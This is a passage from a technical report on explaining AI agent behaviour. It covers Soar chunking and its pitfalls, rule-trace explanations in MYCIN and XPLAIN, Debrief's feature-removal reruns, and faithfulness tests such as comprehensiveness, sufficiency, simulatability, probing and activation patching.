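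| Firing | What the rule did | What it contributed to the chunk |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Gave the substate a link to the top state | The link to the top state |
| 28 | Copied down the name of the operator, pick-up | The operator is pick-up |
| 29 | Noted which block the agent wants | The operator specifies a block |
| 30 | Proposed the operator move-gripper-above for that block | The block has nothing on it; the gripper is raised, empty and above something else |
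| 31 | Applied that operator by sending a command | Where gripper commands go, and the command itself |

Backtracing starts at firing 31, which tested seven facts. Three belonged to the higher state, so Soar saves them as conditions. Firing 30 created three of the four local facts, and firing 27 created the other. Firing 30 tested nine facts, five in the higher state and four local ones that came from firings 27, 28 and 29. Those three firings lead back to the pick-up operator in the higher state, where the search ends.

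The resulting rule has 14 conditions and two actions. Eight conditions come from firings 30 and 31, and the other six come from the three earlier firings. Roughly, the rule sends the gripper above a block if the agent has selected pick-up for that block, the block has nothing on it, the agent is not currently evaluating an operator, and the gripper is empty, raised and above something else.

Identities ensure that the command goes to the right block. The block is named "mblock" in the rule in firing 30 and "des" in the rule in firing 31. Firing 30 created the fact that contains the destination and firing 31 tested that fact, so Soar treats the two names as one object. The block that has to be clear is therefore the block the gripper moves to.

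In later runs, the chunk can send the command as soon as the agent selects pick-up under these conditions. The agent doesn't need to propose or select move-gripper-above first, so this part of the trace no longer includes that operator. The chunk also combines the conditions for proposing an operator with the operator's effects, which Soar usually keeps in separate rules. A reader can see that the gripper had to be empty, but not that this was originally a condition for proposing the move.

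### What Soar has to record at the time

To reconstruct the five firings afterwards, an engineer needs the facts each rule tested and created, the variables and limits in the original rules, and the links from each fact to the firing that created it. All of this must be recorded separately while the agent is learning, before the substate disappears.

Chunking and the detailed recording that "explain" relies on are both off by default in Soar. The engineer has to turn them on, and can record every chunk or only chosen ones. According to the documentation, recording adds so little overhead that the developers often leave it on for every chunk when debugging.

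With a record available, the engineer can step from one firing to another, switch between the general rule and the particular objects it matched, or have Soar draw the whole network of dependencies. But the part of the command that should show where each limit on a variable came from is not yet implemented.

If nobody kept a record, the chunk's name gives a few clues about how it was learned. According to Soar's *chunk* reference page, the default name includes the rule that produced the result, the type of impasse and the decision cycle. The gripper chunk's name contains "OpNoChange" and "t6", which show that the agent learned it in decision cycle 6 because it had an operator it couldn't yet apply. Engineers can instead choose plain numbering, which gives names like "chunk12" that reveal very little.

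Soar does much of the same analysis even with learning off. It builds a temporary rule, called a justification, to work out how long a result should last, and deletes the rule when its conditions no longer hold. An engineer can have the "explain" command record justifications too, and so see how a result was derived in an agent that never learns.

An older chunk can also fire during the reasoning that produces a new one. Backtracing then includes that firing as a single step, without the steps the older chunk replaced, so a full account of the new rule also requires the older chunk's record. For an agent that has been learning for months, the chain of records could be long, and one missing record would leave the account incomplete.

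### How a chunk can misrepresent its source

A chunk may also give a result that the original reasoning would not have given. Soar's manual documents several causes, most of which involve a reason that chunking couldn't detect or couldn't express as a condition on the higher state.

One cause is a test for something absent from the substate. Suppose a robot inspects a shelf, adds a note to the substate for each fragile object, and decides that the shelf is safe to move if there is no such note. Soar can trace a fact to the rule that created it, but it can't trace a fact's absence in the same way. It therefore drops the test, and the new rule might mark a shelf as safe even with a vase on it. Tests for absence in the higher state don't cause this problem, which is why the gripper chunk could include the condition that the agent was not evaluating an operator.

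Engineers can set Soar to reject chunks that depend on the absence of local facts. Soar accepts them by default because the missing test is harmless in many agents, and rejecting these chunks would prevent all learning in some.

Soar also leaves most of the knowledge used to choose between operators out of the rules it learns. In practice, an answer can depend on this knowledge, although the traditional reasoning was that preferences only help an agent find an answer sooner and that the tests for a right answer belong elsewhere. For example, a robot looking for keys might give "search the attic" a "worst" preference, so that it tries every other room first. When it selects the attic, it concludes that the keys must be there. A learned rule that leaves out why the attic came last could place the keys there before the robot has looked anywhere.

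The "add-osk" setting makes Soar include the preferences that affected the choice. For example, if the agent chose a move because it was rated "best", the facts behind that rating also become conditions of the learned rule. Preferences that require or prohibit an operator are included regardless of the setting. According to the manual, the setting is off by default because it slows the agent down and many agents don't need it. The command's reference page gives the same default in its text but marks the setting as on in its summary, so an engineer should check.

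This omission is especially unfortunate for explanation, because one of the first questions people ask about a decision is why the agent chose one option over another. Under the default setting, a chunk usually doesn't contain the answer.

Another error arises when several matches produce the same fact. Suppose a rule adds "there is at least one dirty dish" to the substate. With three dirty dishes, the rule fires three times, but memory holds only one copy of the fact, so the agent issues one command to start the dishwasher. A chunk learned from this episode matches each dish separately and issues three commands. To issue only one, the chunk would need a condition meaning "any of these", which Soar can't currently construct in such cases. The manual's workaround is to put the shared fact in the higher state.

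Facts from long-term memory cause different problems. A robot might look up where the cups are, retrieve "left-hand cupboard", and learn a rule that sends it there. If it retrieved the fact directly into the substate, the fact counts as local and doesn't become a condition of the rule. The rule will then send the robot to the old location even after it stores a new one. Chunking also has no access to the reasons for a retrieval. Memory may have returned this fact only because it was the most active at that moment, and might return a different one later.

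Some designers exploit this so that an agent that learns from instructions doesn't need to hear them again each time. They have the agent store the instructions in memory and recall them in a substate, and the resulting rule works without them. The designer must then make sure that the rule still tests the features of the situation to which the instructions applied, or it will fire in situations they didn't cover.

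A chunk can also contain conditions that were never part of the reasoning. This can happen when a substate uses an object it has already passed up to the higher state. Soar may then have no way to refer to that object in the new rule, so it searches memory for the shortest chain of facts leading to the object and adds that chain as conditions. Because these conditions reflect how memory was structured at the time, the rule may fail to apply in situations where the original reasoning would have worked.

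An engineer can detect some of these problems from the statistics Soar keeps for each chunk. They show whether the reasoning tested for the absence of a local fact and whether Soar had to repair the rule. Neither happened for the gripper chunk.

### Why Soar avoids learning from chance

According to the manual, Soar creates no chunk if the result depended on an operator that the agent selected at random, by numerical preference or through reinforcement learning. The same reasoning could have produced a different result, but a chunk would produce the same one every time. The eight-puzzle agent described earlier picked "8 down" over "1 right" by chance. If it had made that choice inside a substate and turned the outcome into a rule, the rule would have repeated the choice whenever it applied, and a reader might think the agent had a reason for it.

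Laird gives the same restriction and mentions plans to relax it, so that agents can learn such rules once enough experience shows that they are very likely to be right. The reference page for the "chunk" command contradicts both accounts. According to that page, Soar currently allows such rules, and a filter for operators "selected probabilistically" is among the features not yet enabled. Anyone who relies on the restriction should test whether their version of Soar enforces it.

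Where the restriction applies, the agent can't replace the reasoning with a single rule, so it has to go through the substate every time. This makes the agent slower, but has the useful side effect of keeping its steps in the trace.

### Rules with learned numbers

Reinforcement learning in Soar adjusts a special kind of rule that tests for a proposed operator and gives it a single number, for example "at column 3, row 12, moving left is worth 1.5". Nason and Laird introduced the mechanism in *Soar-RL* to let agents use statistics about how well their actions had worked. Utilities serve the same purpose in ACT-R.

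Several such rules may match one operator, in which case Soar adds up their numbers. Soar's *Reinforcement Learning*, another chapter of the manual, writes the total for taking action *a* in state *s* as

Q(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₙφₙ(s, a)

where wᵢ is the number in rule *i*, and φᵢ is 1 if the rule matches and 0 if it doesn't. The total, called a Q-value, estimates future reward. After each choice, Soar's usual method changes it by

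δ = α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where *r* is the reward received, Q(s′, a′) is the value of the next choice, α is the learning rate and γ determines how much future rewards count. By default, α is 0.3 and γ is 0.9.

In the manual's example, two rules give an operator values of 2.3 and −1, for a total of 1.3. The agent selects it, receives a reward of 1, and next selects an operator worth 0.5. The total changes by 0.3 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 1.3) = 0.045. Soar divides the change equally between the two rules, whose values become 2.3225 and −0.9775.

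Both rules get the same increase, although one had raised the operator's value and the other had lowered it. The new numbers therefore don't show which of the two features led to the reward. An engineer can still read each rule's conditions and see what its number applies to. But the manual calculates that a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells with four possible moves would need four million rules if each combination of cell and move had its own.

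Chunking and reinforcement learning can also work on the same rule. Suppose an agent plans a route in a substate and gives the route a value of 0.8. If the planning involved no random choices, chunking can create a rule with that value, which later rewards adjust. After fifty trips, the value might be 0.3. The record from "explain" would still correctly show why the agent has a rule for this route and why its value started at 0.8, but it would not include the fifty trips that changed the value to 0.3.

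### What "correct" means for a chunk

According to the manual, a chunk is correct if, when Soar keeps it from firing, the agent reaches an impasse, repeats the substate reasoning that produced the chunk, and arrives at exactly the same results. A chunk that applies where that reasoning would never have occurred is over-general, and therefore incorrect. The dishwasher rule applies in the right situations but is still incorrect, because it gives three results where the substate gave one.

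This definition suggests a direct test, which is to block the chunk and see what the agent does. The developers have designed, but not yet implemented, a command that would do roughly this and flag any chunk for which the agent failed to learn a duplicate.

A correct chunk repeats any mistake in the original reasoning, but it doesn't reach the result the way the substate did.

That difference affects how to explain the agent's later actions. When the gripper moves later, it moves because the situation matched the chunk's 14 conditions. The five firings explain why the agent has that chunk. Saying that the agent had just considered and selected move-gripper-above would be a plausible explanation of the later movement but not a faithful one, because it describes the episode in which the agent learned the rule.

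## How is a raw trace turned into an explanation people can use?

A log of every rule that fired can be accurate and still not help the person who asked the question. Programmers ran into this problem in the 1970s with expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as rules and use it to give advice.

### Answering "why" and "how" by replaying rules

The best-known example is MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on treating infections. Its explanations grew out of a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of the work, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed, in the programming language LISP, the rule behind the program's current question. The team then realised that an English version would partly justify the question to a doctor. A later survey of 200 physicians found that good explanations were the most important requirement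 for such a system.

*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how the mature version of MYCIN worked. MYCIN reasons backwards from goals. To identify an organism, it looks for rules that could do so and treats their conditions as new goals, which it settles by trying more rules or asking the doctor. It records this process in a tree, where each entry contains a goal, the rules MYCIN tried, whether each rule succeeded and, if not, why it failed. The doctor can move up the tree by typing WHY and down it by typing HOW.

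Suppose MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. If the doctor types WHY, the program prints a rule that uses the answer to work out the organism's category. It separates the conditions it has already established, such as the organism's shape, from the one it still needs. A second WHY brings up the next rule, which uses the category to identify the organism. If the doctor types HOW about one of the established facts, MYCIN names the rule that supplied it or, for a fact the doctor entered, prints "You said so". It can also explain why it did not reach a conclusion, by finding the rules that would have led to it and reporting why they did not apply.

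### What a rule trace leaves out

William Clancey discovered the limits of this method when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. One rule forbids prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. Clancey (1983) points out in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that MYCIN could cite this rule but not the reason for it, which is that the drug builds up in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Nobody had included the reason because the program gives the right advice without it. Doctors often couldn't readily justify the rules they followed either.

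The order of MYCIN's questions was also hard to explain. The program tries rules in numerical order, and the numbers depend only on when someone entered each rule. It may ask about alcoholism before steroids only because the alcoholism rule has a lower number. The person who wrote a rule may have had a good medical reason for putting one condition before another, but MYCIN has no record of it. Some conditions only prevent silly questions. For example, one checks that the patient is over 17 before the program asks about alcoholism.

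A trace can also contain too much. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, gives an example from a program that set doses of the heart drug digitalis. The program's trace of how it allowed for a patient's thyroid disease lists four actions. Three update internal lists, and the fourth sets a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. A doctor would have to guess that the program was lowering the dose. The trace also gives no medical reason for the reduction. Swartout compares the program to a cook who can bake a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

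Programmers can write explanations by hand and attach them to parts of the code, but someone may later change the code and forget to update the explanations. Swartout's XPLAIN addressed this by having an automatic programmer write the advice program from medical facts and general principles, and record how it derived each part. The record links a lower dose of digitalis to the fact that high calcium makes the heart more sensitive to the drug.

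Neches, Swartout and Moore (1985), in *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems*, argue more generally that systems explain themselves badly because their builders don't record the knowledge and reasoning behind the design. Paris, in *Explainable Expert Systems*, gives an example from a program that recommends improvements to LISP code. With an ordinary rule, the program would just tell the user to replace the command SETQ with SETF. With a record of the design, it can add that SETF is more general, which makes the code easier to maintain. Paris concedes that some programmers would disagree, but they can at least see the reason for the advice.

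Southwick's *Explaining reasoning* (1991) distinguishes three kinds of explanation that these critics wanted. Its example is a program that diagnoses a clogged fuel filter as the cause of a dead car engine. A trace explanation cites the rule that a spluttering engine may mean a faulty filter. Southwick considers such explanations shallow because the rules themselves are shallow. A strategic explanation is that the program checked the fuel system first because the symptoms pointed there. A deep explanation is that a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor.

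Users often want deep explanations, but these give the reason for a rule rather than the steps the program followed. "The patient is six, and a rule forbids tetracycline under eight" faithfully describes how MYCIN ruled out the drug. "It would have blackened the child's teeth" is a good reason for having the rule, but MYCIN didn't use that fact in its reasoning. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, came to regard such justifications as after-the-fact accounts of a design, which help people interpret and improve a rule but don't prove it correct. An explanation can include both kinds of reason as long as it distinguishes them.

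### Debrief: finding reasons by experiment

*Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, a system that lets a user question a Soar agent after it flies a simulated fighter mission. To explain a decision, Debrief puts the agent back in the situation where it made that decision, changes the situation and observes whether the decision changes, rather than replaying the rules that fired.

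One reason for this design is that a Soar agent can't inspect its own rules. Johnson describes the restriction as deliberate, because people also find it hard to introspect on how their memory works. Engineers can examine the rules from outside, but Debrief is itself a set of more than 1,700 Soar rules and has no such access. It works as follows:

1. During the mission, Debrief records each use of an operator that the engineer has marked as explainable, along with whatever has changed in the agent's state since the last recorded event. It stores this information in chunks.
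2. When the user asks about a decision, Debrief reconstructs the state from those chunks.
3. It copies the state into a workspace with no connection to the simulated aircraft and lets the agent decide again, to check that it makes the same choice.
4. It removes one feature of the situation at a time and reruns the decision. If the agent now chooses a different operator, the feature mattered. If that feature is an object with properties of its own, Debrief tests those in the same way.
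5. It reports the features that mattered, and may add an action that the agent would have taken if things had been slightly different.

The check in step 3 is necessary because Debrief saves the state only after the agent has selected an operator, and by then the state may already have changed. If the agent doesn't make the same choice again in the saved state, Debrief recalls the preceding state and looks for a combination of the two in which the agent does.

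The engineer has to tell Debrief which parts of the agent's memory are worth recording and what kinds of values they can have. The engineer doesn't have to specify how the agent uses them, because the experiments are meant to find that out.

### Seven reruns of one decision

In Johnson's example, the agent is on patrol when its radar picks up an unidentified aircraft, or "bogey". A friendly surveillance plane confirms that the bogey is hostile. The agent closes in, destroys it with a missile and goes back to its patrol.

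Afterwards, the user picks the line "I started using my weapons" from a summary of the mission and asks why. Debrief finds that the agent selected an operator called Employ-Weapons just after deciding what path to take towards the bogey. It reruns the decision with nothing changed and gets the same choice. It then reruns the decision seven more times, altering the situation each time. Two of these reruns show that the bogey mattered, and the other five show which of its properties did.

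The explanation mentions, among other things, that the agent had already chosen its path for the intercept. Debrief adds that under slightly different circumstances the agent would have flown towards the bogey to reduce the distance.

The user can then question one of the reasons, for example by asking why the agent believed its rules of engagement allowed an attack. Debrief finds the point where the agent formed this belief, identifies the operator responsible, and runs the same kind of test. It reports three factors: the bogey was hostile, the agent had identified it electronically, and the surveillance plane had confirmed the identification.

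Debrief needs only seven reruns for a situation with so many features because the first rerun takes place in a substate, where Soar learns a chunk from the result. The chunk's conditions are that the bogey is the main threat and is hostile, that the agent has contact with it and has chosen an intercept path, and that the rules of engagement allow an attack. If Debrief removes an irrelevant feature, the chunk still matches and supplies the answer at once. A new rerun is necessary only when the chunk no longer matches, which nearly always means that Debrief has removed an important one. So although Debrief can't read the chunk, it can find out what the chunk depends on by checking when it fires. The same chunks can also save reruns when a user asks about a similar decision on a later mission.

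In a typical run, the agent fired over 6,000 rules, whereas Debrief stored several hundred chunks to record what happened. Debrief could explain or describe 66 types of event in fights against one or two opponents, using a vocabulary of 259 words and phrases.

Johnson tried the system informally with fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve. They found the explanations very helpful for checking the agent's behaviour and gaining confidence in it. They also kept asking about the agent's beliefs, so Johnson added that type of question. The paper reports no scores or comparison with pilots who had no explanations, so the trial shows at most that the explanations were plausible.

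### What Debrief can miss

The reruns provide better evidence of accuracy. If the agent no longer attacks once Debrief removes the bogey's hostile status, the decision did depend on that status, at least in that situation. Researchers now apply similar removal tests to neural networks. Debrief finds only the facts a decision depended on, not the sequence of rules that led from those facts to the choice.

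Debrief can also miss reasons that depend on something being absent. If the agent fires partly because no friendly aircraft is nearby, Debrief has nothing to remove, and the chunk from the first rerun may omit the condition too. In Johnson's workaround, the programmer stores an explicit value such as "unknown" when information is missing, and Debrief can then remove that value like any other. This works only for absences that the programmer anticipated.

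Removing one feature at a time has another weakness, which Johnson doesn't discuss. Suppose either the electronic identification or the surveillance plane's report would have been enough to justify an attack. Removing only one would not change the agent's decision, so Debrief would list neither as a reason, even though the agent would not have attacked without at least one of them.

Removing a fact can also create a situation that makes little sense. The agent may then infer the missing fact again, or reach an impasse because its state has become incoherent. Debrief has to distinguish these effects from a real change in the decision. If the agent has learned new rules since the mission, the initial check will show whether its choice has changed, but not whether it now makes the same choice for different reasons.

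### Explaining from a log

Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, borrowed Debrief's idea of returning to a recorded situation but left out its experiments. Their system was part of Full Spectrum Command, a game that trained US Army captains to command about 120 simulated soldiers. Conventional game software, not Soar, controlled the soldiers. When the player ordered a platoon to clear a building, the program divided the task into securing the perimeter and assaulting the building, then divided the assault by floor and by room.

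The program logged five kinds of record: shots fired, new units, changes to units, new tasks and changes to tasks. A mission of between half an hour and two hours produced thousands or tens of thousands of records. For the review afterwards, the program marked nine types of key event on a timeline, including casualties, first contact with the enemy, and the start and end of each platoon's tasks. The player could also click on a soldier and choose from five questions about his platoon:

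| Question | What the answer contains |
|---|---|
| What is its mission? | The task and the steps it consists of, such as securing the perimeter and then assaulting the building |
| What is the mission's status? | Which steps are active, waiting or complete |
| How is it organised? | Its squads and the number of soldiers in each |
| How many soldiers does it have? | The total, with the numbers killed and wounded |
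| How much ammunition is left? | A colour code for each type of weapon |

None of these is a "why" question. Van Lent and colleagues acknowledge that the program couldn't explain why a platoon should secure the perimeter before the assault, because the task definition contained the order but not the reason for it. MYCIN had the same difficulty with tetracycline. Like Swartout, van Lent and colleagues proposed having a program derive the behaviour from basic principles.

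In a 2003 Army evaluation, 60 per cent of the soldiers thought the game had high training value, but the results didn't cover the explanations. A separate evaluation of the explanations was only planned at the time of the paper.

Taylor, Knudsen and Holt (2006), in *Explaining Agent Behavior*, returned to the simulated fighter pilot. They objected that Debrief was too closely tied to the agent and slowed the agent down. Their system extended a toolkit called VISTA and used a second program to produce explanations from a log of the agent's behaviour. The log alone doesn't contain enough information, so developers also give this program knowledge about aircraft and weapons, and about how and why they designed the agent's goals.

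The user can click on an aircraft to ask about its altitude, for example, or on a goal to ask what allowed the agent to pursue it, what it was for, and why the agent wasn't doing something else. The user can ask only about the moment on display, but can move back and forth through the recording.

Keeping the two programs separate leaves the agent free to do its job and makes it easier to use the explainer with other agents. But the explainer can't directly access the agent's decisions, so it has to reconstruct them. If a developer changed the agent without updating the explainer's knowledge of the agent's design, the explanations could describe the old agent, just as Swartout's handwritten text could stop matching the code.

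Taylor and colleagues tested the system with six software testers and six engineers who had experience building such agents. Half of each group used the full display, and the other half used a reduced one. The participants watched three recorded missions and judged whether the agent had behaved correctly. The agent behaved correctly in one mission, chose the wrong missile in another, and began the intercept too early in the third.

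People who had the full display described the agent's reasoning better, were more accurate about times and distances, and were mostly more consistent at spotting errors. Errors were hardest to see from outside when the agent did the right thing, or nearly the right thing, for the wrong reasons. The groups were small, and the paper gives no scores for them. The full display also showed the enemy's range and bearing, the agent's goals and the mission's milestones, so the improvement may have come partly from this extra information rather than the explanations.

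### Completeness, readability and distortion

Langley and colleagues require an agent to report its actions in more or less detail, but there is no obvious point at which to stop adding detail. Clancey observes that an explanation of the tetracycline rule could continue down to chemical bonding, and that where to stop depends on what the listener knows and needs. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, therefore ask for explanations that adapt to the user and allow follow-up questions. They also require the program to generate its explanations from the same knowledge it used to solve the problem, so that simplifying the wording doesn't change the account of the reasoning.

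Leaving out technical details can remove the real reason for a decision. The digitalis program's list updates can safely be omitted from a short answer because they played no part in setting the dose. MYCIN's rule numbers are just as technical, but they may be the only true answer to "why did you ask about alcoholism first?" An explainer that keeps only medical reasons could not answer that question without inventing something. Debrief uses a better criterion, keeping an item if changing it would change the decision.

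Developers may also leave out explanations that embarrass them. Early versions of van Lent and colleagues' system could explain the behaviour of squads and smaller teams. The developers removed these explanations partly to keep the player's attention on platoons, which is reasonable when training a captain. They also removed them because they revealed behaviour that didn't follow Army doctrine and that people hadn't noticed from watching the soldiers. Even if the remaining explanations were all true, they could give a player too favourable an impression of how the soldiers worked.

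A third risk is replacing an awkward mechanism with a familiar story. Clancey reports that medical students learned to associate low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by thinking of "bacteria eating glucose". Research has discredited that account, but it still helps students remember the right diagnosis.

One safeguard is to give a short answer first and let the reader follow each statement back to the records behind it, as doctors could with MYCIN's WHY and HOW. This requires the developer to keep the full log. Debrief works without one, so a user who doubts its list of reasons can ask for more experiments but can't look up which rules fired.

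## How can we test whether an explanation is faithful?

Nobody can test the definition of faithfulness directly, because there is usually no independent description of the agent's process to compare the explanation with. Researchers instead work out what else would have to be true if the explanation were faithful, and check that by experiment. A step-by-step explanation has to meet three demands:

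1. The factors it cites affect the behaviour.
2. It leaves out nothing decisive.
3. The order of its steps matches the order of dependence. Changing an early step should change the later steps that rest on it, and changing a late step should leave the earlier ones alone.

Most tests address only one or two of these.

### Removing the cited factor, or everything else

The simplest tests change the agent's input. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two scores for programs that classify a text and highlight the words behind the decision. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to its original choice on input *x*, and let *r* be the part of the input that the explanation cites:

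comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

A high comprehensiveness score means that the choice depended on the cited part. A negative score means that the model was more confident in its choice without the cited part. For sufficiency, a lower score is better, because it means that the cited part was nearly enough by itself.

Suppose a delivery robot at a kerb chooses to wait with probability 0.90, and its explanation cites a red light. If a tester removes the light from the camera image, the probability falls to 0.30. If the tester removes everything except the light, the probability is 0.85.

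- Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, so the light mattered a good deal.
- Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, so the robot needed little else.

Suppose the robot also has a backup, a detector for approaching cars that affects the choice only when no light is visible. With both the light and the detector removed, the probability of waiting might be 0.05. The light then accounted for 0.85 of the original 0.90, and the score of 0.60 was too low because the backup partly made up for the missing light. A stronger backup might keep the probability at 0.88 without the light. Comprehensiveness would then be 0.02, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the light played no part. Sufficiency would still be 0.05, so when both scores are low, it is worth looking for a second route to the same choice. Debrief, which removed one feature at a time, could miss reasons in the same way.

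The tester also needs a baseline for the scores. Removing any patch of the image might change the robot's behaviour, so DeYoung and colleagues also report scores for words chosen at random. For explanations that rank every word, they average the results of removing the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent, so that the score doesn't depend on one cut-off. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out that removal can also create inputs unlike those the model normally receives. If a grey patch covers the light in a street scene, the robot may react to the patch rather than to the missing light.

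### Why human ratings measure plausibility

DeYoung and colleagues also had passages that people had marked as the evidence for each answer, so they could compare each explanation's agreement with those markings to its removal score. For a model that judged film reviews with about 97 per cent accuracy, they ranked the words by attention, the network's internal weighting of its inputs, and again with LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. The attention ranking agreed better with people's markings (0.42 against 0.28, where 1 is perfect), but it identified less of what the model depended on, since removing its top words lowered the model's confidence less than removing LIME's (0.13 against 0.19).

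Measuring how well people perform with an explanation doesn't test whether it is faithful, because an unfaithful explanation can also help them. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random nouns and verbs when its answer is right, and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted nouns and verbs, and would make better decisions, even though the highlights wouldn't show how the system reached its answers.

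### Predicting what the agent will do in a new case

Other tests measure simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict the agent's behaviour from its explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two versions. In forward simulation, the observer predicts the output from an input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees the original input, output and explanation, and predicts the output for a changed input. For example, someone told that the robot waited because the light was red should predict that it will cross when the light is green.

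People would often predict that anyway. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore asks for two predictions. The predictor P first sees the original input *x*, the answer *y* and the changed input *x′*, and then sees the same material with the explanation *e*:

first prediction = P(x, y, x′)

second prediction = P(x, y, e, x′)

The gain is the accuracy of the second set of predictions minus the accuracy of the first. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also uses this kind of baseline.

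Human observers are expensive, so many studies use language models instead. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* points out that these models can predict the answer without using the explanation. The result also depends on which model makes the predictions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tried five simulators, from a small open model to a much stronger commercial one. Explanations from two untrained models helped none of the simulators. After training, the explanations helped the weak simulators but made the strong ones worse, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

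*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness. That is fair only if the tester chooses the new cases well. With the mechanical Tower of Hanoi player, for example, predictions based on the planner's reasons are wrong only if the tester changes the starting position.

### Reading information from a network, and changing it

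The tests so far treat the agent as a closed box. A researcher with access to a neural network's internal values can also test claims about what happens between input and action.

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read a given piece of information from those values. If *h* is the list of internal values at some point in the network, a common form is

probability that the light is red = σ(w·h + b)

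where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new examples. High accuracy means that the information is there to read, but not that the network uses it. A probe might equally well read the colour of a parked van. A powerful probe can also do much of the work itself, so a careful researcher trains the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

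A model can contain many units that are easy to interpret but don't contribute to its answer. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) searched the weights of four language models for units that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, then tested which of these units contributed to the models' true-or-false verdicts. In each model, one or two units accounted for more than half of the total effect. Many others had equally readable labels but did nothing or pushed against the verdict.

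To find out whether a component matters, researchers have to change it. Ablation disables a component by setting its activity to zero, to its average, or to its value on an unrelated input. Activation patching replaces the component's value with its value on a particular second input, written as do(a := a(x′)). For example, suppose a model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". If researchers patch in one internal value from a run on "Rome is the capital of" and the answer becomes "Italy", that value carried the information about the city. This is better evidence than a drop in accuracy, because almost any damage can make a model worse but few changes would produce "Italy".

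Networks have backups too. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disable some attention heads (components that move information between words), others become more important. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this compensation by comparing a head's direct contribution with the effect of disabling it. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word, but disabling it lowers that score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

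Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this repair only looks like a rescue. They varied the strength λ of an important unit's signal, where 1 is normal, 0 is neutral and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. The contribution of a later unit *r* followed a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

If γ_r is negative, the later unit counteracts the signal even in a normal run. When the signal is removed, the unit seems to compensate for the loss, but it has only stopped counteracting the signal. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well. The finding is limited to one kind of task and a well-studied circuit in an older model, and the line holds only between −1 and 1.

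This matters for ablation because setting a unit to zero and setting it to its average correspond to different values of λ, which also vary from one input to the next. The two methods can therefore give different estimates of the unit's importance. In the robot's case, a single deletion couldn't distinguish a car detector that switches on when the light disappears from one that had supported crossing all along.

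### Testing the order of the steps

To test the third demand, we have to check how internal values depend on one another. Researchers usually write the explanation as a small causal model and check whether the same changes affect the model and the network in the same way.

Suppose someone claims that a network adds three numbers by first computing m = a + b and then m + c. The researcher finds the internal values that seem to hold *m* and runs the network on 2, 3, 4 and on 1, 6, 5. Copying *m* from the second run into the first should give 7 + 4 = 11 instead of 9. Repeating this for *n* pairs of inputs gives a score:

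agreement = (1/n) × the number of pairs where the network and the causal model give the same answer after the same swap

The claimed order also implies that changing *m* should change the answer, while changing *c* should change the answer but not *m*. A probe could find *m* in a network that never used it, but swapping in a different value of *m* would not change that network's answer.

A high score supports the causal model only for the inputs tested and at that level of detail. The researcher also has to choose where to look for *m*. Someone who tries hundreds of locations may find one that works by luck, so they should confirm it on new pairs.

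Researchers can check the tests themselves on networks whose mechanism is already known. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes how such networks are made. A compiler called Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. These weights look nothing like those of a trained network, so a second project, InterpBench, retrains the network to respond to swaps as the program would, and penalises any influence from parts outside the intended circuit. The paper's benchmark has 84 such circuits with 163 labelled components, so an explanation of a component can be judged right or wrong.

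*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cautions that the "ground truth" in known-answer benchmarks remains tied to particular tasks and constructions. A more specific worry is that penalising influence from outside the circuit discourages the backups that make ordinary networks hard to test, so a method could do well on these benchmarks and still fail on a network with several routes to the same answer.

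### The same tests on a symbolic trace

Soar meets each of the three demands only in part by construction.

| Demand | What Soar guarantees | What still needs a test |
|---|---|---|
| Cited factors affect the behaviour | A rule fires only if all its conditions match | Whether the agent would have chosen differently without that rule |
| Nothing decisive is missing | With full printing on, the log contains every rule firing, preference and impasse | The effects of random picks, outside events and learned numbers |
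| Order matches dependence | A rule that uses a fact fires after the rule that created it | Which earlier firings a later step depended on |

An engineer can start by replaying the run from the same initial state with the same rules. If the agent takes a different path, the record is missing something that affected the original run. In the eight-puzzle run, that would be the random choice at the first tie. The engineer has to restore that choice to get the same path every time.

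Deleting a condition takes more care. If the engineer deletes "the gripper is empty" from a rule and reruns a case where the gripper was empty, the rule still fires. The condition matters only when the gripper is full, so the engineer has to test that case too.

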